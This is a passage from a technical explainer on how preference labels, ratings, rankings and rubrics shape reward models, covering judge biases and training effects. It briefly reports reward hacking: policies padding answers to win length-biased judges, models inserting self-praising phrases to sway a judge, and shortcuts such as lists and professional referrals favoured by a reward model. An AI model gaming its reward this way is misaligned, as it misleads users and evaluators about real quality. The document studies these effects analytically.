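Comparisons did better than ratings on all four measures. Kendall's W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. In a related calculation in the paper, the advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, where a written scale gives the least guidance, and smallest for colouring.

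The study also collected far more data from comparisons than from ratings. Each expert rated a painting once on each quality but compared 612 pairs from 50 paintings, so every painting appeared in about 24 comparisons. Of the roughly 115 hours of expert time, comparisons took 108 and ratings 7. One expert's comparisons, which took about seven hours, produced a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the full panel's comparison ranking. Ratings from three experts, which took under an hour and a half in total, correlated 0.910 with the full panel's rating ranking. The two correlations use different standards, but ratings look like the better use of limited expert time. A trial with an AI judge suggested that rankings settle well before 612 pairs, so the researchers probably collected more comparisons than they needed.

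To separate the effect of format from that of the number of judgments, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared paintings directly and on 28.7% when the verdicts came from ratings. This test is fairer because each expert's verdict on a pair now rests on one comparison or one rating per painting. But a five-point scale forces many ties among 50 paintings, and a tie counts as disagreement if another expert favors one of the two, so the coarse scale again explains some of the remaining gap. The order of the tasks may also have raised agreement on the comparisons, since the experts always rated first and compared after a two-day break, when they already knew the paintings.

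Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes a similar case for LLM judges. The paper asks how well one judge could rank AI systems with an unlimited supply of prompts. More prompts average out luck, but they can't average out a judge's private liking for particular systems. The ceiling on reliability is therefore

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges' differing views of them)

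The ceiling for a panel of nine judges giving ratings from 0 to 5 was between 0.600 and 0.792 on four sets of prompts. Removing three judges that were weak, old or duplicated raised the ceiling to between 0.798 and 0.929. The ceiling for comparisons against a fixed baseline system was 0.986.

That last figure comes from only 11 systems and four judges. Dropping the oldest systems, which were easy to tell from the rest, lowered the ceiling to between 0.954 and 0.974. Anand argues that even the bottom of the uncertainty range, 0.824, is above every ceiling measured for ratings. This is true for the nine-judge panel, but on the better panel, which the paper treats as the main one, three of the four rating ceilings are above 0.824. Comparisons are probably more reliable here, but by a smaller margin than in the headline result.

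The comparisons also introduced a position effect. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.17 for evenly matched answers. With random order, an effect of that size would shrink reward gaps by less than 1%. But the effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one.

These results are compatible with the finding that comparisons are easier to sway, because reliability measures agreement, and judges can agree on a mistake. If every judge prefers assertive answers when comparing, the assertive systems win consistently, and the formula counts their advantage as a real difference between systems. A more sensitive format picks up small differences in style as well as in quality. The painting study is less prone to this problem because its third measure checks the rankings against quality levels that experts had agreed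 on in discussion, though those levels are still the experts' opinion.

### How ratings go wrong

Each rater uses a scale in their own way. As a rough model, a rater's score is

rating = a + b × quality + noise

where a is how generous the rater is and b is how widely they spread their scores. Among the art experts, average ratings ran from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ran from 10% to 81%. (Some of this may reflect the paintings, since each panel saw a different category.) If the harshest expert rated one painting and the most generous rated an equally good one, the second would look 1.35 points better.

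A rater's generosity, a, behaves much like a position effect. It cancels from the difference when the same person rates both answers, and it becomes noise when developers assign raters at random. If one model's answers tend to go to generous raters, it biases the results in that model's favor. Subtracting each rater's average fixes this if the raters saw answers of similar quality. The spread, b, is harder to deal with because a plain average gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale.

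In a direct comparison, neither a nor b changes which answer a rater prefers. But the experts had habits in comparisons too. Their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. Each expert also chose painting A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. That could be a position effect, or the better painting may have been in position A more often.

Ratings also bunch near the top of the scale. Bansal and colleagues found that about 80% of answers scored above the midpoint, and that people gave many of them a perfect 7. GPT-3.5 rarely gave a 7, but it rated most answers 5 or 6 and gave both answers the same rating in more than half of the pairs. If one answer deserves a 7 and another would deserve an 8, both receive a 7 and the reward model learns no difference between them, while answers that deserve a 5 and a 6 stay distinct. The scale therefore loses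 the most information about the best answers, and it loses more as a policy improves and more of its answers reach the top.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of answers, 50 times with ratings and 50 times with comparisons. On a 10-point scale, the average difference in ratings was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet the judges still picked winners when comparing answers, and a single comparison matched the same judge's most common verdict 86% of the time. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can turn weak or non-existent preferences into verdicts.

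The ratings may be at fault instead. Both sets of answers averaged about 9.3 or 9.4 out of 10, which leaves little room for one to score higher. The paper's statistical test doesn't settle the question, because it checks whether the first set outscored the second across all the questions, and real differences in opposite directions would cancel out. Without an independent measure of quality, we can't tell whether the comparisons exaggerate small differences or the ratings hide them.

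Better design can reduce some of these faults. Anand compared a generic 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's own rating instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same prompts, systems and judges, the ceiling for one judge rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the share of variation in scores that came from differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. Anand changed the instructions, scale and reference answers together, so the test doesn't show which helped.

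### Setting the scale with a few trusted ratings

Comparisons give an order but no fixed zero point or unit, and ratings supply both. Zhao and colleagues combine them by choosing a few paintings as anchors, usually two each at levels 2, 3 and 4, on which the experts' ratings agreed most closely. They estimate every painting's score q from the comparisons while pulling the anchors towards their rated levels, then convert q to the five-point scale:

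final score = 1 + 4σ(aq + b)

Here a and b are constants chosen to fit the anchors, not the rater habits above. To check the method, the researchers estimated q with both Elo updates and Davidson's version of the Bradley-Terry model. The two sets of final scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without them, so the choice between these two estimators matters little. Because both used the same anchors, their agreement doesn't show that the anchors are right.

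For a reward model, the spacing between scores matters more than the zero point, and comparisons record that spacing poorly when raters all agree. A small set of carefully rated answers could show that one unanimous win is worth two points and another only a fraction of a point. The paper doesn't test this on language-model answers.

It does include a test of the two formats as training labels. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, label about 3,000 new paintings in different ways, then trained a copy of the model on each set of labels to predict scores. These are the average rank correlations with the experts' combined scores:

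| Training labels | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.504 |
| The model's own ratings | 0.557 |
| Majority verdicts from its own comparisons | 0.628 |
| Its comparisons, converted to graded scores | 0.709 |

The score in the last row also benefited from giving less weight to close pairs; without that step it was 0.660. The order of the three methods stayed the same when the researchers used the experts' plain average ratings as the standard instead of their combined scores, which come mainly from comparisons and so might favour comparison labels. The best method then scored 0.621. So here, unlike in the study by Bansal and colleagues, training on comparisons helped even when ratings were the standard.

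### Ranking three or more answers

A rater can also put several answers in order at once. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers,

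P(A, then B, then C) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C))

If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the rater has a 66.5% chance of picking A first and then a 73.1% chance of picking B over C, so the whole ranking has a 48.6% chance. With only two answers, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Under this model, A ranks above B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), whatever else is in the list. Splitting rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, therefore gives the right reward gaps on average. But treating those pairs as independent makes the estimates look more certain than they are, because the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers come from only eight choices.

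Rankings also hide contradictions, because a rater who ranks three answers can't report preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The labels therefore look more consistent even if the judgments behind them are not. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 judges compare answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in separate pairs. The verdicts on three answers contradicted each other in 10.8% of samples for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The art experts' comparisons were contradictory in 0.1% to 4.5% of triples.

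The Plackett-Luce model assumes that a third answer doesn't change the odds between the other two. Suppose A and B are equally good, but B's score rises by 0.5 when a very wordy third answer makes it look pleasingly brief. If the wordy answer appears in half the rankings, B ranks above A 56% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.25 in B's favour. This bias towards B depends on which other answers the developer happened to include.

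Tripathi and colleagues measured how often an LLM judge reversed its ranking of answers A and B when they replaced a third answer, C, with D.

| Judge | Third answer listed last | Third answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Reversals were more common when the changed answer came before the other two, so the judge's reading order seems to matter as well as the content. But reversals alone don't contradict the Plackett-Luce model. If A leads B by 1, two independent rankings would put them in opposite orders 39% of the time, even if the third answer had no influence. A judge that ranks the same answers nearly the same way every time would produce far fewer of these chance reversals, but the paper doesn't report how often they occur when the same three answers are ranked repeatedly. The model would be violated if, over many repeated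 rankings, A ranked above B at a different rate with C as the third answer than with D. Varying the other answers and their order would turn some of the effect into noise, as random display order does for pairs.

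## Do rubric-based labels avoid these biases?

Rubrics avoid some of these biases. When a judge checks a single answer against a rubric, no answer can gain from appearing first. The reward depends on the items the rubric's author listed and the weight each one got, so the size of a reward gap no longer comes from how often raters disagree. LLM judges still respond to the order of the options they are shown, and training on rubrics can still favour longer answers.

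### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward in two ways. In the explicit version, an LLM judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list, with labels such as "essential" or "optional", and gives one overall score from 1 to 10.

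One of their medical prompts describes a man with severe acidosis, too much acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 units but recommends only about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The table applies six of the seven criteria, slightly shortened, to two invented answers. Answer A does the calculation and recommends all 780 units. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

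| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the working | 3 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 3 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 2 | No | Yes |
| Total | 22 | 11 | 11 |

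Both answers get a reward of 0.5, although A's advice could harm the patient. If a doctor compared them and chose B, a pairwise label would record only that B won, not that the dose decided it or that A had the better calculation. The rubric total also leaves out these details, and equal rewards don't train the policy to prefer B. But the developer still has the separate marks and can change the weights without collecting new labels. Doubling the weight on the dose puts B ahead by 0.59 to 0.41.

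For their explicit runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the individual weights with fixed ones: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a listed mistake. The seventh criterion covers one such mistake, failing to warn about correcting too fast. If only B gives the warning, B leads by 0.55 to 0.45. The model that wrote the rubric had given this criterion a fifth of the weight of an essential one, while the fixed scheme gives it nine-tenths. A Bradley-Terry model would estimate the gap between A and B from raters' choices, using an assumption about their noise. With a rubric, the gap depends on weights that somebody chose, and collecting more labels won't correct badly chosen weights.

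The judge's mistakes still matter. If the judge passes a criterion of weight w with probability t when the answer meets it and f when it doesn't, meeting the criterion adds w(t − f) to the average total instead of w. Suppose a judge marks formatting correctly 98% of the time and accuracy 70% of the time, whether or not the answer meets the criterion. Then t − f is 0.96 for formatting and 0.40 for accuracy, so with equal weights, formatting counts 2.4 times as much as accuracy. The same directional bias arises when raters judge fluency more reliably than accuracy.

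### What a rubric leaves out

A developer can turn rubric scores into pairwise labels by picking the answer with the higher total as the winner. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that pairwise labels can't be turned back into rubric scores, because each label combines all the criteria into one verdict. If a rater prefers answer B, the label doesn't show whether they cared about the dose, the explanation or simply a shorter answer.

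The conversion gives only a winner, though. A lead of 0.1 doesn't show whether 55% or 95% of people would prefer the answer, so rubric scores can't replace votes when the developer wants to know how divided people are.

The derived winner also matches people's preferences only if the list contains what they care about. Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's marks on 100 answers by hand and agreed with 90.9% of the marks, weighted by importance. They also agreed with its preferred answer in 48 of 50 pairs. Most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. This shows that people and GPT-4o apply a list in much the same way, but it doesn't test whether the list is complete. Many of the pairs may also have been easy, because the researchers had created some answers to score full marks and others to score badly.

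*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives a simple example of an incomplete rubric. A prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this, so both get the full reward, even though one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds a correct but unnecessary remark about solubility.

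Rezaei and colleagues prove that the resulting error in each training step is at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor that reflects how strongly the policy responds to training. Their proof assumes that the ideal reward is a weighted checklist. Even then, the limit is reassuring only if the missing criteria carry little weight, and rubric writers have no direct way to know whether they do.

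### Rubrics against direct scores

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. OpenAI models with access to reference answers wrote the rubrics, which averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. Training made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to produce answers that scored above the average of the 16. In the main baseline, GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

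In relative terms, the implicit rubric method beat direct scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physicians' rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench gain is partly due to training and testing both using rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPQA has fixed correct answers, so the smaller gain there is stronger evidence that the policy improved.

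Prompt-specific rubrics did better than a generic list of four equally weighted criteria, such as correctness and conciseness. The best-performing method had the judge give a single score, which doesn't show how it combined the criteria. Explicitly summing the scores for each criterion did slightly worse overall.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer it is based on. Each policy was trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

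| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Either a reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 points, and using both adds 12. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat scoring against a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though they call the improvement significant.

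The weights made little difference in these tests, and the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more. Removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% with the full rubric to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Differences of a point or two may be noise, because what appears to be the same full-rubric method scored 35.9% in the table above.

The researchers also tested whether rubrics help judges agree with human preferences. They took 3,027 medical answers that clinicians had approved, had OpenAI's o3 make a worse version of each, and screened the results by hand. Judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often with a rubric than without one, and small judges improved the most. But o3 often worsens an answer by removing facts or warnings, the same things a rubric based on a good answer lists, so the test doesn't show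 whether rubrics predict people's choices between two ordinary answers.

None of the arms used a Bradley-Terry reward model. The paper criticises preference-based reward models for learning superficial features such as length, but its experiments don't test that claim.

### Rubrics against Bradley-Terry

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, do include a Bradley-Terry baseline. Their alternative is simpler than a prompt-specific rubric, because it uses ratings on the same fixed qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, for every answer. They also trained both kinds of reward together. One language model feeds two final layers, or heads. One learns from pairwise labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other learns to predict the ratings. These are the RewardBench scores for a model with 2 billion parameters:

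| Reward | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry alone | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Quality ratings alone | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Bradley-Terry head after joint training | 72.8% | 71.0% |
| Ratings head after joint training | 63.6% | 65.4% |

Bradley-Terry clearly beat quality ratings when each was trained alone, but the ratings covered fewer answers (about 240,000 in the first setting and 20,000 in the second), so this doesn't show that pairwise labels are the better format. Joint training improved both heads. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more, with its ratings head rising from 66.0% to 79.9% in the smaller-data setting.

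The gain for the Bradley-Terry head is harder to interpret because its baseline scores come from an earlier paper and the joint model was trained on extra labels. In the same comparison, a Bradley-Terry model that was also trained to generate text reached 71.5% and 69.5% without any quality ratings, which is about three-quarters of the joint model's improvement. On hard chat questions, joint training raised the Bradley-Terry head's score from 38.0% to 45.5% in the larger setting, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

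### Longer answers can still win

If most criteria require something to be present, adding a sentence to an answer may raise its score and will rarely lower it. Results from Rezaei and colleagues suggest that policies learn this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics for 1,500 general prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its answers with another model's. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

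| Training reward | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Direct score from an LLM judge | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Rubrics plus new criteria, compared with the initial model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Rubrics plus new criteria, compared with the latest model | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16.4 points, but the gain disappeared after adjustment for length. Direct scoring shows the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to rubrics, but writing down the criteria didn't prevent it.

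The last two rows show the researchers' remedy, which adds criteria during training. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into about eight new weighted criteria. One of these penalised listing too many details. The length-controlled win rate rose by 2.4 to 3.5 points, much less than the ordinary win rate did. Writing new criteria from single answers raised it by only 1.4 points, so comparing answers seems to help reveal what a rubric has missed.

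Style can also influence the marks on individual criteria. Rezaei and colleagues describe earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to rate the advice as relevant.

### The order of options and criteria

A rubric often describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and an LLM judge may favour a description because of its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tests this by showing six judges the same descriptions in ten orders, so that every score appears in every place equally often. A judge that ignored order would choose each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, three of the judges chose as follows:

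| Judge | First option | Last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

This differs from a position effect between two answers because every answer is scored from the same list of options. Suppose the score 5 is always listed last and a judge picks the last option 10% of the time regardless of quality. An answer that deserves a 2 then averages 2.3, one that deserves a 4 averages 4.1, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.8. As with position effects between answers, this shrinkage becomes a directional bias if it is stronger for some criteria than for others.

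The order of the criteria also matters when a judge scores several at once. It significantly changed the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale. A shift that raises every answer equally cancels out when answers are compared, but the researchers tested average scores, which can't show whether every answer shifted equally.

Averaging over ten orders of the score options, instead of using one fixed order, changed the top-scoring answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. A preference for options in one position can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS-120B had almost none and its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Whole-number scores often tie, so averaging may have broken some ties instead of reversing a real preference.

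Telling the judge to ignore the order barely helped, but showing it worked examples of a low and a high score reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human scores that ten orders gave, while asking ten times in the same order gave only 8% of it. The study didn't train a policy on these scores, so it is unknown how much of the effect would carry over to a trained policy.

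### When preferences shape the rubric

Some developers write rubrics from answers that a rater has already ranked. If raters favoured long answers, a model asked to identify what the preferred answers have in common might write "gives a thorough explanation" as a criterion. The bias towards length would then be part of the rubric and count towards the score. A developer can at least read that criterion and delete it, whereas a preference hidden inside a reward model is much harder to find and remove.

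*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) tries to limit this problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sees four answers to each prompt, ordered by their existing scores, and then writes three to five criteria for that prompt. Its instructions are to treat the order as guidance and not to reward wordiness by itself.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that rubrics made from preference data can absorb the biases of the people or models that supplied the preferences, though they don't measure how often this happens. Their system, OpenRS, doesn't use preference labels to write the criteria for individual pairs. Instead, the judge writes those criteria by following a general guideline, which the researchers improved by keeping the edits that best matched about 2,000 human preferences. If those people favoured longer answers, this selection could still keep an edit that rewards length.

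### Comparing answers one criterion at a time

OpenRS and MatrixReward both compare two answers on each criterion separately. This keeps the reasons for a verdict but brings back the effect of answer order, so both systems can show the judge each pair in both orders.

In OpenRS, the judge first lists how the two answers differ and writes weighted criteria for those differences. It then scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average. Jia and colleagues trained the same policy on the same data with three different rewards:

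| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without JudgeMark-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| Rubric, one answer at a time | 69.4 | 74.4 |
| Rubric, two answers compared | 71.3 | 75.6 |

Most of the advantage comes from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the three policies scored 43.8, 49.4 and 54.4. Without it, scoring single answers with a rubric was no better than using the scalar reward model, and comparing answers was only one point better. The OpenRS judge also had 235 billion parameters, so its general ability may explain some of the gain.

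With an 8-billion-parameter judge, OpenRS scored 9.8 points higher on RM-Bench and 16.1 higher on JudgeBench than a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million preference pairs. It scored 3.1 points lower on RewardBench 2 and 2.9 lower on PPE Preference, which tests how well a reward predicts people's choices. Training on preferences may therefore still be the better way to predict people's choices, including any biases in those choices.

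In MatrixReward, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge compares all 28 pairs on each criterion, with ties allowed. Each answer gets a win rate for each criterion. The method gives more weight to criteria that separate the eight answers and less to those that duplicate others, then combines these weights with the preset weights. The final reward measures how close an answer is to the group's best results and how far it is from the worst.

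The last step can change which answer ranks higher. In one worked example, a weighted average gives one answer 0.670 and another 0.623. The distance method, with the same weights, gives them 0.607 and 0.669, which reverses the order. The example doesn't establish which order is right.

Shen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each method and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. MatrixReward reached 63.0, compared with 61.8 for the next-best pairwise method and 56.1 for the best method that scored answers one at a time. Using only the preset weights lowered its score to 60.2, and replacing the distance calculation with a weighted average lowered it to 59.8. Building the same matrix by scoring each answer separately gave 57.9, so most of MatrixReward's lead over single-answer scoring came from comparing the answers.

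That lead was 17.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.8 on Arena-Hard v2, but only 0.8 on WildBench and 2.0 on WritingBench. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test a policy by comparing its answers with another model's. Some of the lead may therefore come from training and testing in the same format, as Bansal and colleagues found with ordinary comparisons. The same model judged answers in both training and testing, so learning to match that judge's habits would count as an improvement.

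Comparing every pair of answers on every criterion took 112 calls to the judge per prompt, while scoring each answer once took 8. Asking for all the criteria in one call per pair cut the 112 calls to 28 and lowered the average score by only 0.8 points.

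## Which of these distortions change the trained model?

Directional bias can change the trained model under every common training method, because it changes which answers score highest. Attenuation matters less, making no difference when the developer picks the best of several answers but weakening or slowing training that uses the size of the rewards. The size of the reward gaps matters most when improving answers to one prompt makes answers to another worse. Few experiments change only the labels and then measure the trained model's answers, and most of those test random errors.

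### The case that order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate reward gaps. Developers use it to find good answers, so it only has to put answers in the right order. They call this order consistency. If two answers have true rewards r₁ and r₂ and learned rewards s₁ and s₂, the condition is

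(s₁ − s₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

The learned reward can then be any strictly increasing function of the true one, even if it changes the sizes of the gaps between rewards unevenly. The condition must also hold across answers to different prompts. Ordinary comparisons can't guarantee this because they don't determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards.

The argument assumes that raters pick the better answer at least half the time, and that their accuracy rises with the true gap and depends on nothing else. On average, the true order then agrees with more labels than any other order does, so a model that predicts the labels well should recover it. The argument therefore covers only attenuation, though it holds even with a lot of guessing and careless clicking. It fails under directional bias because raters who usually choose a longer, worse answer are right less than half the time on that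 pair.

The formal guarantee is much narrower than the idea behind it. Suppose a model agrees with at least 1 − δε of the labels, with ε below 0.15, and raters are accurate enough on all but a share κ of pairs. The model then correctly orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs. "Accurate enough" means right at least 91% of the time, and the threshold is higher for smaller ε. The model has to agree with at least 98.4% of the labels even to guarantee the right order on half of all pairs. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the guarantee doesn't apply to data like theirs.

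If all that matters is how the reward model ranks answers, it doesn't have to be trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method, which trains a classifier to predict from each answer separately whether it won or lost, then uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward.

The comparison of the two approaches covered more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A public reward model supplied the "true" scores, and a parameter, β, set how consistently simulated raters chose between answers. The public model then scored the answer that each learned reward ranked highest among 500 answers to a prompt.

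One set of runs used 40,000 labels throughout and varied β so that between 5% and 38% of them were wrong. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. The earlier rough estimate of the error rate for InstructGPT's raters was 16%, which is in the range where the classifiers did better.

The choice of pairs also mattered. The researchers scored ten answers to each prompt and compared either the middle two or the best and worst. Comparing the middle two often produced a reward model that couldn't improve the answers at all. Comparing answers to different prompts helped a lot in that case, but made little difference when the paired answers were already far apart in score. Pairs chosen at random, as is usual, had an average score gap close to that of the middle two.

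Pairs with wider score gaps are better for learning the order of answers because raters make fewer mistakes on them. Raters label about 67% of random pairs correctly when β times the standard deviation of the scores is 1, and 78% when it is 2. But close pairs are better for learning the distances between answers, according to the paper's analysis of reward sizes, because a small error in a win rate near 100% produces a large error in the estimated gap.

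These experiments can't show that ranking responses in the right order is enough for reinforcement learning. The researchers designed the simulated raters to meet the paper's assumption, and they tested every reward model with best-of-n selection because training a policy for each run would have cost too much. People may also find it harder than simulated raters do to judge whether a poem is better than a piece of tax advice.

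### Choosing the best answer or training with a KL penalty

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Attenuation does no harm there as long as it doesn't change the ranking.

Training with a KL penalty is different. The policy that maximises the usual objective is

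π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ)

which gives the factor e^(Δ/λ) used earlier for the odds between two answers. The table applies it to the learned gaps from the forced-choice example with θ = 3. The two answers are equally likely at the start, and the last column assumes that both are among the n answers.

| Answer | Learned lead | Chance with λ = 0.5 | Chance with λ = 0.385 | Picked by best-of-n |
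|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better by 1, gap learned exactly | 1.00 | 88% | 93% | Always |
| Better by 1, raters guess on ties | 0.77 | 82% | 88% | Always |
| Equally good but longer, gets every tie | 1.10 | 90% | 95% | Always |
| Better by 1 but shorter, longer answer gets every tie | −0.10 | 45% | 44% | Never |

When raters guess on ties, the trained model gives the better answer six percentage points less often. The developer can reverse this drop by lowering λ to 0.385, but if the reward model also favours length, the lower λ strengthens that bias too, from 90% to 95%. In the last row, best-of-n does worse than training with a KL penalty. A bias just large enough to reverse the order of the two answers makes best-of-n pick the worse one every time, while the KL-trained policy gives each about equally often.

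As λ gets smaller, the KL-trained policy behaves more like best-of-n with a large n. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. Some of those longer answers are better, but suppose two answers were equally good and the longer one still won 56% of the time. The reward model would then score the longer answer 0.24 higher, and the ideal policy would write it 62% of the time with λ = 0.5 and 99% with λ = 0.05.

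Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested whether the size of the gaps matters in practice. They replaced each reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of a reasonably good answer to the same prompt. This keeps the order of answers but compresses the gaps among those above the reference. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With λ = 1, the raw rewards make the second answer about ten times as likely relative to the first as it was at the start. The transformed rewards make it only 1.01 times as likely.

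The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model on both kinds of reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training on the transformed rewards produced better answers at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger PaLM 2 model and a separate reward model. The model trained on raw rewards used more lists and more often told people to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the reward model favoured. Both rewards rank the answers to each prompt identically, so the ranking can't explain the difference. Shrinking the largest rewards improved the trained model, so even accurate Bradley-Terry gaps aren't necessarily the best ones for training. However, the separate reward model learned from the same preference data, so it may share any bias in the labels.

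Reward size can also matter for best-of-n if the developer adds several rewards together. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another wins 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced answer. In the same study, adding transformed rewards also improved best-of-n selection. *InfAlign* (2024) reports that the best transformation depends on the starting model, the reward model and how the developer selects answers after training.

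A reward model can also slow training by giving similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens even if the reward model ranks those answers perfectly. They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the true reward. One artificial reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63.

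The researchers had put all the rewards on a common scale, so multiplying them by a constant would not have solved the problem. The comparison covers only the first six passes through the training prompts. With longer training, the less accurate rewards stop helping sooner than the more accurate ones and can make the answers worse.

### Normalising rewards within a group of answers

Some algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), have the policy write several answers to the same prompt and then normalise their rewards:

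normalised reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the average removes only the added constant, which doesn't affect the ideal policy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that doing this alone didn't change their results. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes any factor that shrinks or stretches all the gaps between rewards for a prompt equally, but it preserves the rewards' order and relative spacing.

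The table shows the normalised rewards for three answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, assuming the reward model learned each score from comparisons with the worst answer.

| Answer | True rewards | Raters guess on ties (θ = 3) | Half the raters always guess, the rest have β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
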